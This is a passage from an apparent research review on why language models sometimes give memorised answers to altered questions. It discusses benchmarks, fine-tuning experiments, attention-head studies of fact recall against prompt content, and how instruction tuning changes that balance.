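The simple edits in *MATH-Perturb* are also newly written questions, and they come with the originals. The three models in the table that wrote out long reasoning (o1-mini, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) scored within 1.5 points of their results on the originals, so memorised answers can't explain much of their success on MATH. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored five or six points lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

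In medicine, *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%. These scores combine the two years, but even if half of the questions came from 2025 and all of Grok-4's roughly 35 errors were among them, it would still have scored about 91% on the 2025 exam. However, some of the 2025 questions may have been online before the models finished training.

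High scores on new exams are evidence that models can do more than recite. They are much weaker evidence about shortcut overrides, because the usual method or diagnosis is right for most exam questions. A model could score very well and still fail when a detail makes the usual answer wrong.

### An ethics case without its dilemma

In a classic medical ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs to survive, and the question is whether doctors should overrule them. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, which Shelly Soffer and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025, tested commercial models on altered cases of this kind. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where part of the team works, the researchers changed the transfusion case to state that the parents had already consented, but many models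 still recommended overriding the parents' refusal.

The child would get the blood either way, but a hospital that followed the advice might start a dispute with parents who had agreed to the treatment, or even take them to court.

The researchers also altered the surgeon riddle, which became famous as a test of gender bias. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon says they can't operate on the boy because "he's my son!" The surgeon is the boy's mother, which many people fail to consider because they assume that surgeons are men. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but some models contradicted this by giving the memorised answer that the surgeon must be his mother.

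In both cases the wrong answer closely fits the original version but contradicts a fact stated in the altered one, so misunderstanding of medicine is an unlikely cause. But Mount Sinai's account gives no error rates, and these examples can't show how common the problem is.

### Replacing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, then answered the original and altered versions of these 68 questions.

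Every model did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B went from 55 to 29, or from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 18 and 25 questions each, though the paper's text and table differ on how many each model lost.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because each question still requires the same medical reasoning. A model that had worked out the right treatment should notice that it is missing from the list. But the errors aren't shortcut overrides in the strict sense. The familiar answer is no longer an option, so a model that gets the question wrong must have chosen something else.

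Models might also avoid "none of the other answers" in general. Exam questions usually ask for the best of the available options, so a model trained on them could reasonably choose the second-best answer when the best is missing. One control would be to replace a wrong option with the same phrase and check whether scores stayed the same. Another weakness is that a model that always chose "none of the other answers" would score 100% on the changed questions. Selectivity corrects for the same problem in everyday questions.

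### Misleading cues in clinical cases

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong action. In one, a drowsy patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots. Doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain in such patients and to order a head scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so bleeding there is impossible, and the right choice is to ask for more information. GPT-4o still considered bleeding in the brain possible, and cited the patient's abnormal brain-wave recording as evidence.

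On another question, o1 recommended rechecking an unreliable blood pressure reading, which is usually sensible. It justified this by inventing a cuff that measures blood pressure on the forehead. The familiar response seems to have led the model to make up a fact to support it.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%. The physicians had two hours for all 100 questions and might have done better with more time.

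Newer models soon scored higher. In January 2026, Shidara, Prem and colleagues gave the same questions to newer models at their highest reasoning settings (*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*). Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. Neither its score nor those of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians' average. But with only five physicians, the plausible range for the human average is 55% to 75%, so the test could easily miss a real difference. The questions are also public, and some of the newer models may have trained on them.

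Shidara and colleagues suggest that the best models may be less prone than physicians to this kind of fixation. They base this on 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The top five models reliably answered 55% to 70% of these correctly, while the physicians averaged 36%. But choosing questions because physicians missed them guarantees physicians a low score. A fair comparison would also include the questions that the models missed most often.

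The test doesn't include the original versions of its questions, so it can't confirm that a model would handle the ordinary case correctly. The usual response is wrong for every question, so a model that had become too reluctant to act on familiar signs could score well. More than half of the questions offer seeking more information as an option, which would suit such a model.

*MedEinst*, the diagnostic test described in the first section, does have matched pairs. Chen and colleagues built 5,383 of them, covering 49 diseases. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid. The main score, the bias trap rate, is

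R = (typical cases diagnosed correctly whose altered version gets the same diagnosis) / (typical cases diagnosed correctly).

If a model diagnoses 80 of 100 typical patients correctly and repeats the diagnosis for the altered versions of 20 of those 80, R is 20/80, or 25%. A fall in accuracy also includes other wrong diagnoses, so R is a closer measure of overrides. Chen and colleagues report that leading models had high values of R even though they diagnosed the typical patients well.

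GPT-5 overlooked the deciding symptoms in more than 35% of its errors. In others, it noticed them but did not analyse them enough, or reasoned its way back to the first diagnosis. This last error resembles the one in the rabbit puzzle.

The choice of cases makes the results harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues kept only patients for whom the original dataset gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival probabilities within half a percentage point of each other, so that a model would have to use the specific findings. But when two diseases are so evenly matched, the first diagnosis is hardly a template, and a model that repeats it may be unable to tell the diseases apart.

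## Experiments on the cause of overrides

Testing a finished model can show that it fails on altered questions, but researchers can usually only infer that its training data caused the failure. They can get more direct evidence by choosing a model's training examples and observing which errors follow, or by changing something inside a model and checking whether its answer changes.

### Training on known puzzles

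Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Everyone in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the task is to work out who is which from what they say.

Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight and his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight, a contradiction. So Ann is the knight and Bob is the knave. Now change Bob's statement to "At least one of us is a knave." If Bob were a knave, this would be true, but knaves never tell the truth. So Bob is now the knight and Ann the knave, the reverse of the original answer.

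Xie and colleagues wrote a program that generates such puzzles with two to eight people, then edits one statement or part of one so that the solution changes. It can also change only the wording, for example by using unusual names. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which means training them further on a chosen set of examples. Each training set usually had 1,000 puzzles with the same number of people.

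Their memorisation score combines success on the original puzzles with failure after an edit:

memorisation score = A × (1 − C),

where A is the share of original puzzles the model solves and C is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the edit. For example, if a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles and then solves the edited versions of 540 of those 900, A is 0.9 and C is 0.6. The score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so 36% of all the puzzles were solved originally but not after the edit.

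An unreliable model that had memorised nothing would also get some edited puzzles wrong. If it had the same chance p of solving each version, and its successes were independent, its score would be p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The fine-tuned models scored about 50% on the eight-person puzzles they had trained on. They generally scored lower on puzzles outside the training set, so training on particular puzzles seems to have caused many of the failures.

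However, the score counts any wrong answer to an edited puzzle and doesn't show how often the model repeated the original solution. It therefore measures dependence on familiar puzzles, and perhaps only some of the failures it counts are shortcut overrides.

One edit came closer to testing for an override by swapping the two roles, so that the puzzle defined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. The models got almost none of these puzzles right, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored the new definition and kept associating knights with honesty. The fine-tuning would have strengthened that association, because knights told the truth in all the training puzzles.

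### Memorising and learning at the same time

The same training also made the models better at new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 of them, with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing would succeed once in 256 attempts, because each of the eight people could be a knight or a knave. Training on puzzles with a given number of people also generally improved performance on puzzles with other numbers of people.

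As training continued, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, but the model also became more likely to solve the edited version of a puzzle it had solved. Both can happen because the score is the share of training puzzles the model solves, multiplied by the share of those it fails after an edit. Suppose a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 75% of those after an edit, for a score of 30%. If it later solves all of them and fails half after an edit, its score rises to 50%, even though its solutions have become more robust.

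A model can therefore both memorise and reason. Xie and colleagues tried to predict which solved puzzles would fail after an edit, using the text of the puzzle, a worked solution and the model's response. They scored the predictor by how often it rated a randomly chosen puzzle that failed as more likely to fail than one that didn't, so guessing would score 50%. On three-person puzzles, it scored 63% for both models trained on answers alone and 79% for GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions. Using Llama3-8B's internal activity instead of text raised the score for that model to 70%. The puzzles a model has merely memorised can therefore be identified to some extent, but not very reliably.

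Results from training on wrong answers also suggest that models learn more than the answers they see. Llama3-8B improved on new puzzles even when every training answer had at least one person's role wrong, perhaps because it could learn from the roles that were still right. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when at most half were wrong.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) examines the internal activity of models that have memorised wrong answers. A model trained on the false sum 42 + 58 = 137 can repeat it and still work out that 87 + 19 = 106. Internally, the model still computed the correct answers to the memorised examples, even though it gave the wrong ones. Changing the activity that supported correct answers to new questions also disrupted the memorised answers, so both kinds of answer relied on many of the same internal processes.

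An override doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to work out the right answer. In these experiments, the model computed the right answer but gave the memorised one. However, it had been consistently trained to give the wrong answer to those exact questions. With an altered riddle, the wrong answer comes from a similar question, and the model may not compute the right one.

### Sentence patterns as cues

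A template can also consist of grammar alone. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate a subject area with a sentence's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of word types, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where is Paris undefined?" have the same pattern, but only the first makes sense. In their opening example, a model also answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

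To create such an association deliberately, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern, worded vaguely to give no hint of the subject. A sentence about a place, for example, might say it had "a fundamental association" with its country. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on this set and then changed the sentences in several ways.

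The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion weights. The last column is for facts of one kind placed in the sentence pattern of another, such as a country in the pattern for genres.

| Wording of the test sentence | Usual pattern for that kind of fact | Pattern for another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
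| Random words of the same types | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

Replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the sentence pattern stayed the same. Putting the same facts into another pattern lowered accuracy by 37 to 54 points, whether the words were the original ones, synonyms or opposites. The model having memorised that Paris goes with France could explain the first result, but that shouldn't depend on the sentence pattern, so the pattern was also affecting the answers. The model still got 40% to 56% of the cases with a changed pattern right, so it hadn't relied on the pattern alone.

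Accuracy with random words in the usual pattern was only 13% to 24% across the three sizes, so models rarely gave the expected answer to complete nonsense, which limits what the opening example can show. They mostly ignored a reversal of meaning in sentences that were otherwise well formed. Those sentences are closer to altered riddles, which also read normally. But an altered riddle has a correct answer, while the opposites often left a sentence without one. The scores also don't show whether a model that saw a country in the genre pattern answered with a genre, the mistake expected if it followed the pattern.

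Shaib and colleagues found similar signs in models they hadn't fine-tuned themselves. They had models classify the sentiment of tweets using instructions from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with the patterns they considered familiar and 48% with the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

This evidence is much weaker. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar for a given tweet if the model had answered correctly with the instruction's original wording. A model would probably do better on synonymous versions of an instruction it had already followed correctly, whatever the reason for its success. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't have these problems, since the researchers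 chose both the patterns and the facts.

### How stored facts compete with the prompt

To see how a model chooses between a memorised answer and a different one in the prompt, it helps to know how it produces a word. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adds to these lists. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For a given token, layer l changes the list x as follows:

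x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l,

where a_l is what the attention heads add and m_l is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the list for the final token gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Because the layers work by addition, researchers can estimate how much each head raises or lowers the score of a particular answer. The car-wash experiment found a roughly additive shift in the final answers, but it didn't trace the shift to parts of the model.

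Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, introduced the false-capitals test described in the first section, in which London becomes the capital of Poland. They combined 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, giving 62,992 prompts. They mainly used Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could count how often each name occurred in it. The more often a country appeared in the training data, the more often a model gave its real capital despite the prompt.

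They then looked for individual attention heads that favoured one answer. One of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads, in layer 15, consistently raised the score of the real capital relative to the false one. Multiplying its output by −0.7, which reverses its effect and weakens it slightly, raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86% and lowered the share from memory from 43% to 4%.

Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising answers from memory only from 43% to 50%. The head also dealt largely with geography. When Yu and colleagues applied the same change to a wider set of facts, answers from memory and answers from the prompt both became less common, and the model gave more invalid answers. The head strongly affected answers about capitals, but it did not control whether the model used memory or the prompt for facts in general.

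Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, followed the competition through the layers. Their prompts have the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and the question is whether the model continues with "Google" or "Apple". They mainly studied the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, which has 12 layers. Their account has four stages:

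1. In the early layers, the model's representation of "iPhone" contains information that favours "Apple". The representation of "Google" contains the false answer.
2. Attention heads, mostly in later layers, carry this information to the final token, where the model will choose the next word.
3. Some heads raise the score of "Google" because it has already appeared in the prompt. Two others, in the last two layers, also take information from "Google", but they lower its score.
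4. The word with the higher total wins. GPT-2 chose the word from the prompt in 96% of cases.

Surprisingly, the two heads that favour "Apple" mostly lower the score of "Google" and do little to raise that of "Apple". Suppose, with invented scores, that the model gives "Apple" 3 and "Google" 6. If the heads take 1 off "Google", it still wins by 5 to 3. If they take off 5, "Google" is left with 1 and "Apple" wins with its score unchanged.

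Ortu and colleagues similarly intervened inside the model. When they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by five, the share of answers from memory rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%. Answers from memory were also more common when the stored and false answers had similar meanings. This may be relevant to riddles in which one weekday replaces another, but the study didn't test riddles.

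### Do these heads recognise false statements?

The two heads in GPT-2 might lower the score of "Google" because it conflicts with what the model has stored, or they might lower the score of any word the model is about to copy. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, distinguished between these explanations by putting the true answer in the prompt. If the heads respond only to false statements, strengthening them should not make the model less likely to answer "Apple" when the prompt says Apple developed the iPhone.

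Strengthening the heads' attention did reduce accuracy. GPT-2 gave the true answer less than 90% of the time at five times the original strength, and less than 70% at ten times. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten times. So the heads seem to limit copying in general. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by up to ten times. The model still mostly gave the false answer from the prompt, so the effect depended on which heads they changed.

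The prompts also made memory look stronger than it was. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject already contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does. With the heads at ten times their normal strength, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these prompts but 23% of the others. Much of GPT-2's apparent recall must therefore have been copying from the product's name. The difference was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which probably recalled more of the facts.

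Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that changing the wording of the prompt had as much effect as changing the attention heads. They kept only the prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly when the false statement was absent, then repeated the original change to the heads, which raised the share of answers from memory from 5% to 46%. When they left the heads unchanged and replaced the repeated sentence, which had been encouraging GPT-2 to copy, with the question "What company developed iPhone?", the share was 50%.

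### Results in larger and newer models

The heads were harder to find in newer models. Dotsinski and colleagues tried the same methods on Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly as many weights as Pythia-6.9B but is much more capable. They found one head that clearly favoured the answer in the prompt, and several others that shared the role of favouring the memorised answer. Switching off the first head, or strengthening the two most influential of the others, raised the share of answers from memory only from 15% to 22%. The competition between the two answers may be spread over more of the model, or the method may have missed the parts that matter.

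A head's role can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared the effect of a single false sentence with that of a longer passage supporting the same false claim. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, removing one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points after the single sentence but lowered it by 17 points after the passage. Two of the four most influential heads reversed their effect in this way.

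Changes that worked separately could also interfere with each other. After a persuasive false passage, Gemma-2b gave the true answer a probability of 3%. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing ten raised it to only 14%. This is probably because each removal changes the input to later heads.

Li, Chen and Tong got better results by running the model twice. They chose heads whose effect stayed the same across several kinds of prompt, recorded those heads' output in the first run, and added a scaled copy of it back in the second. Across six models with up to 8 billion weights, this could make models give the stored answer even after a persuasive false passage, or make them follow the prompt more closely. So the competition can be controlled in models of this size, but not by assuming that each head always favours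 the same side.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested larger models, with up to 32 billion weights, on the original task about capitals. They converted the activity at each layer into scores for the two answers to see where a model begins to favour one. In every model family, a clear preference appeared only in the second half of the layers, which agrees with the account from GPT-2. The scores show where the preference becomes readable, but not which heads cause it.

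The effect of frequency was less consistent. In 17 of the 31 models, questions about more frequently mentioned countries got more answers from memory, but this was not the case in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models trained on so much text that they memorised even rare capitals firmly. Another possibility is that their frequency measure, based on how common a name is in general text, doesn't match the private training data.

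Small changes in wording had a large effect on whether Qwen3-14B answered from memory. It never did so when given a false statement followed by a plain question. When the question was replaced with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", it answered from memory 95% of the time, although the stored fact and the false statement were the same. It is therefore risky to describe a model as generally inclined to trust its memory or the prompt. The effect of the opening phrase is also relevant to riddles, because altered versions keep the familiar opening.

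### A signal for recall and reasoning

An altered riddle requires reasoning and not just a different fact. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for an internal difference between questions that need reasoning and questions that need recall. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of many questions of both kinds and subtracted one average from the other:

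r = average activity for reasoning questions − average activity for recall questions.

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. Questions such as "What is the answer of (5+2)\*3?" tended to lie towards one end, and questions such as what the capital of the United States is tended to lie towards the other. This held for four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and across different subjects and languages. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along the direction correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed.

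Hong and colleagues then shifted the models' activity along this direction as they answered questions. Shifting it towards reasoning improved accuracy on reasoning questions, and shifting it towards recall did the same for recall questions. This is evidence that the direction affects how well models answer and doesn't just reflect the type of question.

Shifting a model's internal activity towards recall or reasoning isn't yet evidence about overrides, because the researchers knew which kind of question they were asking and chose the shift to suit it. An altered riddle is difficult because it looks like a recall question but needs reasoning. A more relevant test would record the activity for the original and altered versions of the same riddle, then check whether shifting it towards reasoning corrects the altered answer without worsening the original one. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026)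 adds that a measurement at one stage of a model's development can't show whether the direction between recall and reasoning stays the same after more training.

### From capital cities to altered riddles

The training experiments and the studies of models' internal activity are fairly consistent with each other. The Knights and Knaves results are strong evidence that training on particular puzzles can cause a model to fail on near-copies of them, even while it is learning to solve new ones. The internal studies suggest why both can happen at once. As in the toy calculation in the first section, the answer depends on how strongly each candidate is supported relative to the others, which training, wording or a change to a few attention heads can alter.

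But the capital and iPhone prompts, unlike altered riddles, contain the competing answer, so a model can give it by copying "London" or "Google". To answer the altered cowboy riddle, a model has to work out from the word "Monday" that three days have passed. The heads that limit copying may therefore have little to do with overrides, and a model that readily copies from its prompt could still fail the riddle.

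Most of these experiments also measured immediate answers. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, allowed at most ten tokens, even for models trained to reason at length. A model that writes out its reasoning adds its own words to the prompt, which could strengthen either answer. These studies tested the effect of individual heads only in models with up to about 8 billion weights. The effect declined from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, so it may be different in today's leading models.

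None of these studies combines both methods on an altered riddle. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with many copies of an invented riddle and one without it, and give both the altered version. If only the first gave the memorised answer, its training on the riddle would be the cause. They could then copy internal activity from the second model into the first, one part at a time, to find which parts cause the memorised answer to override the correct one. This should already be practical with small open models, and inventing the riddle would avoid uncertainty about whether the models had seen it in earlier training.

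## Models before and after instruction tuning and RLHF

The best way to find out how alignment training affects shortcut overrides is to test the same model before and after that training. Some developers publish a base model alongside a further-trained version, and several studies have tested both.

In several of these comparisons, instruction tuning increased the model's reliance on stored answers, even while the model got better at using its prompt in other ways. The comparisons therefore don't show that instruction tuning or RLHF reliably reduces this reliance. The tests use sayings, labels and facts instead of altered riddles, so most of them are only indirect evidence about overrides.

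### Famous sayings with a new ending

The test closest to an altered riddle is Memo Trap, which Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu wrote for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners. A Memo Trap prompt asks for a quote ending in a particular word, such as "heavy", and then begins a famous saying, "Absence makes the heart grow". A model passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than the usual ending, "fonder". Guessing would score 50%, so a score well below that means the model prefers memorised endings.

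In most series of models, each larger model did worse than the one before. The exceptions were Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM, which recovered slightly at the largest sizes but still fell from above 50% to below it.

Most of the model series were trained only to predict text, but three had further training. OpenAI fine-tuned its FeedME models on model-written text that people had rated highly. Anthropic trained one series to imitate a base model prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and another with RLHF. In all three, accuracy fell as the models got larger, much as it did in the other series. GPT-4 and an early RLHF version of it also scored below 50%.

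Other tasks from the contest gave different results.

| Task | Example | How further-trained models compared with base models |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Similar decline with size |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including the misspelling "prios" | Steeper decline in the FeedME and RLHF series |
| Pattern Match Suppression | End the sequence "A, B, A, B, A" unexpectedly | FeedME sometimes succeeded, while large base models almost never did |
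| NeQA | Choose what a beagle is not | FeedME recovered at the largest size, while most other series got worse |

The result for Resisting Correction may come from a usually helpful habit of correcting errors. People who give a chatbot a misspelled sentence often want it corrected, and raters probably reward corrections, but this prompt asked for exact repetition and gave examples of it.

Memo Trap is weaker evidence about RLHF than it appears, because McKenzie and colleagues gave Anthropic's chat models plain text instead of the dialogue format the models were trained on. This may have made the models behave more like base models, and they might have done better or worse in an ordinary conversation.

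### Larger models and a worked example

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM base models on the contest's tasks. The largest had 540 billion weights, about twice as many as the largest model in the original contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy first fell and then rose as model size increased. The table shows the scores on Memo Trap with and without one worked example in the prompt. The example was another question from the test, with its correct ending.

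| Weights | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 54.6% | 55.9% |
| 8 billion | 33.5% | 38.3% |
| 62 billion | 31.0% | 44.1% |
| 540 billion | 40.2% | 57.8% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model can neither recite the saying nor follow the instruction, so it more or less guesses. Medium-sized models can recite the saying, which gives them the wrong answer, and the largest model starts to follow the instruction instead. They call this explanation speculative. The recovery was only partial, because the largest model still chose the memorised ending about 60% of the time when it was given no example.

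Adding one example to the prompt raised the largest model's score by 17.6 points and the smallest model's by 1.3. The largest model could evidently give the requested ending more often once the prompt showed what the task involved. Prompting it to write out its reasoning helped further.

These PaLM models improved without any alignment training. If a newer and larger chatbot does better on Memo Trap than an older one, its size could therefore be the reason. McKenzie and colleagues also found that Anthropic's larger base models, which were trained only to predict text, first got better at Memo Trap as training continued and then got worse.

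### Labels that contradict their usual meaning

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) compared PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. Each prompt contained labelled texts, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative", followed by a new text to label. In the flipped version, all the favourable reviews in the examples were labelled "negative" and all the unfavourable ones "positive". The 16 examples of each label made the reversed rule clear.

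The researchers scored the answers against the ordinary labels. A model that perfectly followed the reversed rule in the examples would score close to 0%, and one that ignored it would score as well as usual. PaLM's accuracy fell to as little as 31%, so it mostly followed the rule. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell clearly below 50%, the score for guessing.

Instruction tuning did not make the models worse at learning from examples in general. When the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the smallest PaLM. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning strengthened the models' use of examples, but strengthened their existing associations more.

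Tuning can strengthen the influence of the examples and still make the model follow them less often, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the usual meaning of the labels contributes +3 to the log-odds of the ordinary answer and the examples contribute −4. The total is −1, which gives the ordinary answer a probability of 27%. If tuning changes the contributions to +6 and −5, the total becomes +1 and the probability of the ordinary answer rises to 73%.

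The result may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, also instruction-tuned, scored 90.3% with ordinary labels and 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the reversed rule more closely than any version of PaLM. The researchers left OpenAI's models out of the before-and-after comparison because they couldn't tell whether the tuned and untuned versions shared a base model.

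In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse the effect by further training Flan-PaLM on prompts that had no instructions and used arbitrary symbols, such as "foo", instead of the usual labels. A model can't use the meaning of "foo" to label a review, so it has to work out the rule from the examples. They then ran the flipped-label test with the correct answers also reversed, so a higher score meant that the model followed the prompt more.

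| Model | Gain with flipped labels | Accuracy with ordinary labels and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 26.5 points | 63.9% before, 57.6% after |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 33.7 points | 74.3% before, 75.5% after |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 34.0 points | 82.2% before, 84.4% after |

Symbol tuning roughly restored PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels to its level before instruction tuning. Average accuracy with flipped labels was still not significantly better than guessing, so the models had mostly stopped using the labels' usual meanings but did not reliably use the flipped ones. The smallest model also got worse at ordinary labelling.

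Still, symbol tuning avoided a weakness of the reading systems retrained in 2017, which learned to handle only one kind of distracting sentence. The symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels, so the models can't simply have learned to reverse their answers. The models also got better at working out rules for changing lists of numbers, a task that wasn't in their symbol-tuning data.

### Reliance on the prompt during instruction tuning

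Testing only a base model and its finished version can miss changes that occur during training. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much models relied on the prompt over the course of instruction tuning when it contradicted their stored knowledge. This reliance first rose, as expected, and then fell. The fall began quite early in training, while scores on standard benchmarks were still improving.

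Goyal and colleagues found this pattern across three popular instruction-tuning datasets and in the Llama, Mistral and Pythia model families. They attribute it to training examples in which the prompt agrees with facts the model has already memorised. Suppose a passage says that Paris is the capital of France, and the question asks for France's capital. A model can answer correctly from the passage or from memory, and training rewards both. Enough such examples can strengthen the model's tendency to answer from memory.

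This may also explain the initial rise. Early in tuning, a model probably makes its largest errors on examples that it can't answer from memory, and correcting those errors teaches it to read the passage. Once it gets them right, most of the remaining improvement has to come from examples it can also answer from memory. If so, two studies could disagree about instruction tuning because their models had received different amounts of it.

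*Context-Parametric Inversion* reports only limited gains from the remedies it tested. Other studies also suggest that the choice of training examples matters. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction collections and found that few examples depended on earlier text in the conversation. Adding a special indicator to those examples during training improved performance on tasks that required the model to use earlier text.

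*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2026) reports that models tuned on examples with supporting passages rely more on the passages and less on stored knowledge. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models tuned with more context became more accurate when the prompt supported the correct answer, but generally less accurate when it contradicted the answer or gave no context. A model that relies more on its prompt should do better on an altered riddle, where the prompt is right by definition, but false information in the prompt is also more likely to mislead it.

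### False statements before and after tuning

Instruction tuning strongly affects how newer models respond to false statements in the prompt. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three small base models and their instruction-tuned versions false claims, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Each claim came as either one short sentence or a longer passage, which in this example added that Messi had joined the NBA. The table shows how often each model gave the answer from the prompt.

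| Model | Short sentence, base | Short sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much less likely to accept the short sentence, but two of them remained almost as likely to accept the longer passage. Some of the drop came from answers that matched neither fact. Out of 870 prompts, Gemma gave no such answers before tuning and 48 afterwards.

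Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affected the choice between the two answers. In each model, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same before and after tuning. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt's answer reduced that answer's share by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models. Tuning therefore seems to have changed how strongly existing parts of the model influenced the answer, rather than creating new ones.

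Users usually want a model to reject an unsupported falsehood about Messi, but the same caution could cause an override on an altered riddle. The word "Monday" is also a short, unsupported detail that contradicts something familiar. This experiment can't show whether tuning taught the models to discount any brief contradiction, which would probably cause more overrides, or only to resist false claims about the world, which might not affect altered riddles.

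The direction of the change also varies between studies. In the comparison described in the first section, Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training made Qwen3 models answer from memory less often. They used a newer generation of Qwen and different prompts, and their results for Qwen3-14B show how much prompt wording can matter.

### How rewards could favour familiar answers

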